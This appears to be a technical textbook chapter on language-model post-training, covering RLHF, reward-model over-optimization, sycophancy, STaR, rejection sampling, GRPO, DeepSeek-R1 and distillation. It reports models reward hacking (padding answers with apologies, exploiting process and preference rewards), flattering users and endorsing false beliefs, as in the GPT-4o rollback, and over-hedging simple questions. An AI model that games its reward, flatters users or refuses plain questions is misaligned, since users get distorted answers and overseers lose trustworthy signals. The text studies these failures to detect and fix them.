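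| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each response appeared in many pairs. They therefore processed all the pairs for each prompt together. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train student models of every size, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was unstable.

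In the PPO stage, the models being trained generated 256,000 responses, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.02. Training on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on pretraining text, which reversed most of the decline.

The labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Part of this gain came from the demonstrations, so a better measure of what the comparisons added is that labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only what is in the input, InstructGPT made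 up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Two labelers agreed on which response was better 72.6% of the time. The reward model was 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who supplied its training data and 69.6% accurate for other labelers, so it was about as reliable as a second labeler. Because most comparisons had only one label, the data could not show where people disagreed. The labelers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to this group's preferences, not to human values in general.

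InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example, it declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging as a result.

### Over-optimization of the reward model

A reward model is accurate on text similar to what its labelers compared. As the student's score improves, its responses become less like that text and more like whatever the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The student's responses included more and more apologies, its reward rose, and training collapsed.

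Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Because human labels would have cost too much, they let InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and watched the gold score, which first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fit the gold score:

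Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting level at d = a/b. The researchers fitted the curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy were the true score plus normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores would partly select for positive noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. When the true score does fall, the errors must behave differently at the extremes, where the reward model had little or no training data.

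Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score students could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger students did not over-optimize more than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In their setting, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the drift sooner without improving the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

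In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much drift a given amount of data can justify. For a simplified model in which response quality follows a bell curve, they prove that the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. Drift beyond about log M therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimization. By their bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of drift.

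Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, although log M fitted almost as well. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted better. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a student, so their rule for K is a starting point for tuning β.

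According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO also over-optimizes, sometimes before the end of the first pass over the data, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

#### Detection

The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using judgments from people whose labels were not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Regularly reading the highest-scoring responses takes little effort and would quickly reveal problems like the apologies.

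A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will train a student. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on creative writing, one that reasons before choosing between two stories and one that gives only its choice. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, students trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. When judge and student both had 4 billion parameters, the student trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, while the student trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961.

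The comparison is weakened because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The gold evaluator was an answer-only model, so it may share weaknesses with the judges that did better. But the decline from 803 to 501 occurred under a judge that scored 83% on the fixed test, which is reason enough to evaluate the student itself throughout training.

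#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop at the checkpoint where independent evaluations peak. Training a larger reward model, collecting more comparisons, or using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models can delay that peak. Collecting new comparisons of the current student's responses addresses the cause more directly, because they cover text that was missing from the old reward model's training data.

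In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with simulated labels and a 410-million-parameter student. Over-optimization decreased with each round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the student from the instruction-tuned model in each round was the safe choice, because a student that had already over-optimized often failed to recover.

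### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. New human judgments do not necessarily expose it, because the judges may like being agreed with.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began a full rollback on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

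The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model, but ratings from users like them had helped to cause the sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a user wrongly writes that 28 pencils are left, and the student agrees 10% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction, the closed-form optimum raises the rate of agreement to 23% with β = 1 and to 45% with β = 0.5. A student that initially agrees once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time. In general, agreement increases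 when agreeing responses have a higher average of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase it even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best of n responses made the student more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

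Evaluators can use the same kind of prompt to test a model before launch. They ask a question with a known answer, then either repeat it with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is 28, but I'm not sure") or object to a correct answer, and count how often the model gives in. Measuring the reward gap on these prompts before reinforcement learning gives an even earlier warning.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the student from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example it is 1, the amount by which the reward model overrates agreement. They did not train a model with this penalty, which requires a detector of agreement that the student cannot learn to evade. OpenAI responded mostly by changing its procedures. It added tests for sycophancy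 to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Making the signal denser

All of these methods start from one judgment about a whole response. Researchers have tried to obtain more detail in several ways.

A process reward model scores each step of a rationale. On the student's faulty solution to the pencil problem, it should give "3×12=36" a high score and "36−7=28" a low one. The training labels can come from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in mathematical solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps automatically, by continuing a solution several times from each step and measuring how often the continuations reach the right answer. Few continuations of "36−7=28" would reach the right answer, 29, so that step would get a low label.

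Adhinarta and colleagues point out that a process reward model is an additional model to train. Like any other reward model, it can be over-optimized. DeepSeek tried the approach while developing R1 and abandoned it. Its researchers found that steps are hard to define outside well-structured calculations and hard to label correctly, and that the model being trained learned to exploit the scores.

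Token-level rewards can come from ordinary comparisons through DPO's formula. Like a response's log-probability, the implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, apart from the constant with Z(x):

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

If DPO with β = 0.1 lowers the student's probability of 28 after "36−7=" from 0.6 to 0.3, that token's reward is 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) trains a model that scores tokens this way on right-or-wrong labels, then uses the token scores in reinforcement learning. But the labels constrain only the total score for each response, so how that total is divided among the tokens depends on how the model generalizes.

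Scoring against written criteria gives several judgments of each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gave each prompt its own checklist, had a judge model mark every item, and combined the marks into a reward. On medical questions, this worked better than a single overall grade. A checklist for the pencil problem might have items for correct multiplication, correct subtraction, and stating a final number. The faulty solution would earn two points out of three instead of simply losing the comparison. But the usual algorithms add up the points before the update, so the correct multiplication still receives the same weight as the wrong subtraction.

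A judge can also write out its reasoning before it compares two responses. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained such a judge on pairs of its own rationales, one leading to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict. It was as accurate as a Bradley–Terry reward model on familiar kinds of prompts, at about 74%, and more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The reasoning informs only the verdict, so the student still learns from a single preference.

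### Human labels in current recipes

Human comparisons now play a smaller part in post-training than they did in InstructGPT. A program can check results in mathematics and coding, and Adhinarta and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards as standard. They add that simpler algorithms without a value model, such as GRPO, have become popular in place of PPO.

Open recipes have largely replaced human labelers, even when they still train on preferences. Olmo 3, for example, trains on pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a weak model.

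Commercial developers publish less about their methods. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it first fine-tunes its models on ideal responses from people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning with many signals that reward answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its written specification of good behaviour, and for being liked by users. People's preferences were therefore still one of several signals used to train one of the most widely used models, and the developer has to choose how much weight to give each signal.

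## Fine-tuning on self-generated rationales

Many problems in mathematics and programming come with a known answer but no worked solution. A model trained only on the answers learns to skip the working, and human-written solutions are expensive. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman and colleagues had the model write its own rationales and trained it on those that ended in the right answer, without checking the steps in between.

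### The STaR procedure

STaR starts from a pretrained model M, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples.

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem, so that the current model (M itself in the first round) writes a rationale and then an answer in the same style.
2. Generate one attempt per problem with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.
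3. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer and discard the others.
4. For each problem the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. This step is called rationalization.
5. Keep the hinted attempts that end in the right answer, and delete the hint from their prompts.
6. Fine-tune the original model M on everything kept in steps 3 and 5, using the instruction-tuning loss.
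7. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Restarting from M in step 6 limits overfitting, because only the data carry over from one round to the next. In most experiments, the first round had 40 training steps and each later round had 20% more. As in instruction tuning, the loss must include the end marker. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), an early version of a similar recipe left it out, and the share of validation answers that hit the length limit rose to 36%.

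In the pencil problem, suppose again that after "3×12=36, 36−7=" the student gives 28 a probability of 0.6 and 29 a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding picks 28, so step 3 discards the attempt, including the correct multiplication. The student will make the same mistake in the next round unless training on other problems has improved its subtraction. In step 4, the prompt includes the answer, 29, and the student writes "3×12=36, 36−7=29, answer 29". Step 5 pairs this text with the original problem, as if the student had solved it unaided.

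The training input omits the hint, so the student still assigns 29 a probability of only 0.2. The loss on that token is 1.61, the same as for a human demonstration with the same wording. The model learns less per token from attempts that succeed without a hint, since greedy decoding only produces tokens the model already ranked first.

### The filter as a policy gradient

Split a response into a rationale r and an answer ŷ, and let y be the known right answer. The probability that the student solves problem x is

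p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) p(y|x, r)

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this probability is also the student's average reward. Its policy gradient is

∇p(y|x) = E[1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r, ŷ|x)]

where 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If two of eight rollouts are right, the estimated gradient is one eighth of the sum of their two gradients. Apart from the constant, this is the gradient for fine-tuning on the two right rollouts.

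The match is exact only for a single step on fresh random samples. STaR takes many steps on the same data and updates M with text generated by the previous round's model. Greedy decoding also replaces random samples with one typical attempt, which reduces noise but biases the choice of rationales.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, justify sampling in rounds with expectation-maximization, a standard method for models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the rationale. For any distribution q over rationales,

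log p(y|x) ≥ Σᵣ q(r) log [p(r, y|x) / q(r)]

With the student fixed, the right-hand side is largest when q(r) = p(r|x, y), the distribution of the student's rationales among its successful attempts. Sampling and filtering draws from exactly this distribution. With q fixed, fine-tuning on the filtered set raises the bound by increasing the average log-probability of those rationales and their answers. If both steps reach their optimum, the average of log p(y|x) over the training problems can't fall from one round to the next, but this argument doesn't apply to new problems.

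### What the hint changes

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of successful rationales:

p(r|x, y) = p(r|x) p(y|x, r) / p(y|x)

Without a hint, the student samples a rationale r for problem x from p(r|x), and the filter keeps it if it leads to the correct answer y. Each success takes 1/p(y|x) attempts on average, or 1,000 if the student solves the problem 0.1% of the time. Rationalization adds the answer to the prompt to sample from p(r|x, y) directly.

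The hinted model only approximates that distribution, because its output depends on how it responds to the hint. It may write steps that it would almost never write without the hint, or steps that don't support the answer. For example, "3 boxes, 12 pencils, 7 given away, so 29" passes the check. Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing rationalization as an off-policy estimate of the same objective. An exact estimate would weight each rationale by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it, but STaR gives every kept rationale a weight of 1. Self-distillation, covered later, uses an answer-conditioned model to score the student's tokens rather than to write the student's training text.

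### Results on GPT-J

The 2022 experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with five options each, and GSM8K has school-level math word problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
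| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A model trained with STaR nearly matched GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger and scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. Most of STaR's gain over direct fine-tuning came without hints.

Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA scores in the table come from models that had the worked examples in their prompts during fine-tuning. Without those examples, rationalization raised STaR's score from 60.9% to 69.9%, a gain of 9.0 points instead of 3.7.

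The third task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. Without rationalization, the model rarely solved longer sums until it could solve shorter ones. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

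### What the answer filter misses

A problem that the student never solves adds nothing to the training data. On GSM8K, STaR without rationalization ended up training on only 25% of the problems. The student must also solve some problems at the start by reasoning rather than luck. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not start this loop even on arithmetic. Chaudhry's recent experiments show the same dependence on initial ability. The untrained model already solved 98% of a set of test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning made its successes far more frequent but did not enlarge the set of problems it could solve.

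The filter also keeps bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. In the pencil problem, "3×12=35, 35−7=29" contains two errors that cancel out, and training makes both more likely. Suppose a student reasons soundly to the right answer on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. One guess in five is right, so the filter keeps 52% of its attempts, and 23% of those are guesses. With two options, the share of guesses rises to 43%. Problems with a numerical answer are much safer because a random guess is almost never right.

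Zelikman and colleagues give examples of unsound rationales that passed. Asked where a small dog would bark at a squirrel that had run home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and correctly answered "tree". In another experiment, they left hints in some training examples to preserve the model's ability to use them. The model learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. In one rationale, it gave reasons for choosing an airport but answered "train station".

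Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes improbable tokens more likely. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to find solutions to unsolved problems, but the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained by STaR without rationalization. More attempts reached the right answer through wrong steps, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Stronger models seem to tolerate more randomness, since the successors described below sample at 0.7 or 1.0 and still improve.

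In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, and they left it out of their method. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the kept rationales before training, and separately checking those generated with a hint.

### Sampling many attempts

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single greedy attempt with many random ones. It keeps the correct attempts, removes duplicates and fine-tunes once on the remainder. If the student solves the pencil problem in two of eight attempts, both solutions become training examples, and no hint is needed.

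Singh and colleagues repeated this over several rounds in a method called ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. As in STaR, they fine-tuned the original model in every round.

With Google's PaLM 2-L, MATH accuracy reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached only 40.3%, so sampling from the improved model helped slightly more than drawing more samples from the original. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfit because APPS has fewer training problems than MATH. Deciding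 when to stop therefore requires held-out problems.

Continuing from the previous round's model, instead of restarting from the original model each time, gave similar results on APPS but much worse ones on HumanEval, a coding test outside the training data.

A model's own solutions can be better training data than human ones. On about 5,000 MATH problems, with one solution per problem in each set, fine-tuning on the model's solutions gave higher test accuracy than fine-tuning on human solutions. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would already write. But PaLM 2-S learned more from the solutions of the larger PaLM 2-L than from its own, probably because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the problems.

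### Putting failed attempts to use

RFT and ReST-EM still throw away every wrong solution. *V-STaR* (2024) pairs wrong solutions with right ones and trains a second model, called a verifier, on the pairs with DPO. At test time the student writes several solutions, and the program returns the one with the highest verifier score. The student still trains only on right solutions, and each answer requires extra sampling.

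A failed attempt can also become part of a training example. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to revise its own attempt and keeps the revision if its answer is right. In the pencil problem, the sequence would be the attempt ending in 28, then "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over", then a correct solution. The student trains on two tasks: writing the revision given the failed attempt, and writing the whole sequence given only the problem.

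On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 6,000 such examples raised the average over eight mathematics and coding benchmarks from 49.8 to 57.6, compared with 54.3 for RFT on 15,000 questions. But the second task also trains the model to produce the error itself, and the trained model wrote much longer responses full of revisions. He and colleagues shorten the responses with a self-distillation stage.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

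Reinforcement learning can use wrong attempts directly, by giving them negative weights. A reward is called verifiable when a program computes it, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one or running unit tests. A learned reward model can become unreliable on outputs unlike its training data. A verifiable reward avoids this problem, but a student can still exploit a gap in the tests.

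GRPO does this by subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the pencil problem, the two correct attempts had advantages of about 1.73 and the six incorrect ones about −0.58.

Suppose all eight rollouts begin "3×12=36, 36−7=", and then two continue with 29 and six with 28. The weights on the shared beginning add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The update therefore acts only where the rollouts differ, with a total weight of about 3.5 on the token 29 and −3.5 on 28. A filter would give the shared beginning a total weight of 2 and would never directly lower the probability of 28. Real rollouts rarely share their wording this closely, so credit assignment is much less precise in practice.

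The advantages depend on how many of the eight rollouts succeed:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large positive weight and a rare failure a large negative one. If all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, the group provides no training signal, so GRPO also gets no signal from a problem that the student never solves. As the student improves, more groups provide no signal. On Chaudhry's problems of mixed difficulty, the share of such groups rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end.

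The filter and GRPO also differ in how much weight they give to hard problems. If P is the student's success rate on a problem, keeping every correct rollout gives an average gradient of ∇P. Keeping the same number of correct rollouts for every problem gives ∇P/P. GRPO gives roughly ∇P/√(P(1−P)) when groups are large. For a problem that the student solves 1% of the time, the factors multiplying ∇P are 1, 100 and about 10. A cap on correct rollouts per problem, such as ReST-EM's, therefore makes a filter give more weight to harder problems, if the student samples enough attempts to solve them at least once.

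### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined reinforcement learning, filtering and distillation on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. They first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without any demonstrations. The reward was the sum of a score for the right answer and a score for putting the reasoning between designated markers.

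Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer as the model began to check its work and try alternatives, although no training example showed it how. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

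They chose GRPO over PPO partly to save compute, since GRPO needs no value model. They also argue that accurate value estimates are hard to learn here, because the student may later revise or contradict its early steps. On MATH, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but careful tuning nearly closed the gap.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, they trained R1 in four stages:

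1. Sample rationales from R1-Zero, keep those with right answers and a readable format, rewrite them in a clearer style, and fine-tune on a few thousand of them.
2. Run GRPO on problems with verifiable answers, adding a reward for staying in one language.
3. Sample from the resulting model, keep about 600,000 right and readable rationales, and fine-tune on them together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing.
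4. Run reinforcement learning again, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for general helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a competitive programming site, and its ratings work like chess ratings.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
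| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After stage 1, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning in stage 2 recovered most of the difference. Stage 3 is essentially rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a very strong sampler. It improved all four scores, though the added non-reasoning data probably account for much of the gain on general tasks.

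DeepSeek put considerable work into the filter. Stage 3 included problems whose answers a program could not compare reliably, so DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's answers against reference answers. For about 7,700 programming problems without public test cases, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests. The team discarded tests that known correct programs failed, and kept those that exposed known faulty ones. They left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because they could not check proofs reliably. In stage 4, they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training on them led to reward hacking.

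Guo and colleagues also distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models, which outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. This training was off-policy, because the smaller models learned from filtered rationales generated by their teacher, R1, rather than from their own.

### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Results from recent head-to-head tests differ on how much reinforcement learning adds to filtering. Chaudhry compared RFT with GRPO on puzzles that apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 100 problems with the same checker, and each used 19,200 attempts in total. RFT sampled all of its attempts from the base model at the start, 192 per problem, while GRPO sampled from the model as it trained over 300 steps. On problems of mixed difficulty, the base model scored 67.3%, RFT 69.6% and GRPO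 78.8%.

On the hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. The filtered data helps to explain RFT's low scores. Only 595 of RFT's 7,961 kept samples for the mixed set came from hard problems, because Chaudhry kept every correct attempt without a cap.

To see how much fresh samples matter, Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved. GRPO led single-round RFT by 10.9 points on this set, and the extra rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from negative weights, GRPO refreshing its samples 300 times, its higher learning rate, or its larger number of rollouts on this set. The accuracy of the reward clearly mattered. GRPO fell to 47.7% with random rewards and scored 63.7% with rewards for format alone, although each of these controls was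 a single run.

He and colleagues found that filtering (RFT) had a small average advantage over GRPO. With 15,000 questions and equal compute, RFT averaged 54.3 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and GRPO averaged 53.1. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, RFT averaged 46.7 and GRPO 44.8. GRPO did better on held-out problems from the mathematics collection used in training, by 3.6 points on Qwen and 6.0 on Olmo, but RFT did better on several other tests, including AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

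An earlier comparison, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), applied filtering to a steady supply of fresh samples. It drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems and tuned each algorithm separately. RAFT samples four responses per problem from the current student and trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and a correction for slightly outdated samples. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

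| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Filtering came within a point of GRPO on both models. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of its next-token probabilities had fallen sharply, so the student was trying fewer different solutions. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept the entropy higher and improved the later results. Negative weights probably help GRPO partly by preserving this variety.

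Xiong and colleagues also found that wrong attempts can harm training. A plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline lowers the probability of every response to a problem that the student always fails. Removing those problems improved training considerably, and the researchers think GRPO outperforms the plain version mostly because it ignores them automatically. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that subtracting the group's mean reward, which also gives such problems zero weight, brought no improvement on its own.

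Much of the disagreement may come from how long each study trained relative to its number of problems. Chaudhry's GRPO runs went through each of the 100 problems about 24 times, which gave the student many chances to improve on the hard ones, while single-round RFT used only samples drawn before the student had improved. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the students had far more problems and a fixed compute budget, which suits a method that learns quickly at first. RFT is therefore a sensible first step, and testing it takes little compute. If accuracy levels off while the student still occasionally solves some hard problems, further gains are more likely to come from fresh samples and negative weights.

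## On-policy distillation from a teacher model

Filtering and GRPO both need problems with checkable answers. On-policy distillation needs only prompts and a second model, the teacher.

### The procedure

1. Choose a teacher whose token probabilities are available. In the standard version it must use the same vocabulary as the student.
2. Let the current student answer a batch of prompts, and record the log-probability it gave to each token it wrote.
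3. Run the teacher over the finished text. Because the text already exists, one forward pass gives the teacher's log-probability for every token.
4. Subtract the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage.
5. Update the student, and return to step 2 with fresh rollouts.

```
for each training step:
    rollouts, student_logp = student.sample(prompts)
    teacher_logp = teacher.score(prompts, rollouts)   # no generation
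    weight = teacher_logp - student_logp              # one per token, held constant
    loss = -mean(weight * student.logp(prompts, rollouts))
    student.update(loss)
```

On-policy distillation uses the reverse KL weight from the common update, wₜ = log q(yₜ) − log π(yₜ). Thinking Machines implemented it by taking existing reinforcement learning code with a KL penalty and replacing the reference model with the teacher.

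The weights are usually small, so small numerical errors matter. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the average gap between teacher and student was only 0.02 to 0.12 nats per token. The software that samples rollouts often differs from the software that trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The researchers compared these probabilities each time they reloaded the student's parameters, and reduced the average difference from 0.0125 to 0.0048 nats.

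### The pencil problem token by token

Suppose the student again writes "3×12=36, 36−7=28, answer 28", with these probabilities:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, after "3×12=" | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| 28, after "36−7=" | 0.6 | 0.001 | −6.4 |
| 28, after "answer" | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Nearly all of the update applies to the subtraction, though it also slightly raises the probability of the correct multiplication. The final answer is wrong but receives almost no penalty, because any competent reader would expect "answer 28" after "36−7=28".

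Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a real rollout. The student had to work out how many ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the phrases that led it to the wrong answer, and the final answer itself was not penalized.

### From MiniLLM to Qwen3

Two groups developed the method for language models in 2023. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimized the reverse KL divergence over whole responses. Each token was weighted by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, so an early token was also penalized for later disagreements it caused. These sums were noisy. They also favored short responses, because longer ones accumulate more negative terms, and some students began to write empty responses. Small students sometimes produced repeated phrases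 that had high probability under the teacher.

Gu and colleagues added three corrections. They computed the immediate part of the gradient exactly over the whole vocabulary, averaged the later terms instead of summing them, and drew each token from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (20%) and the student's (80%). When they trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher, GPT-4 gave the student's answers 76.4% of the total score it gave the reference answers. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's text scored 73.6%, and the teacher scored 79.0%.

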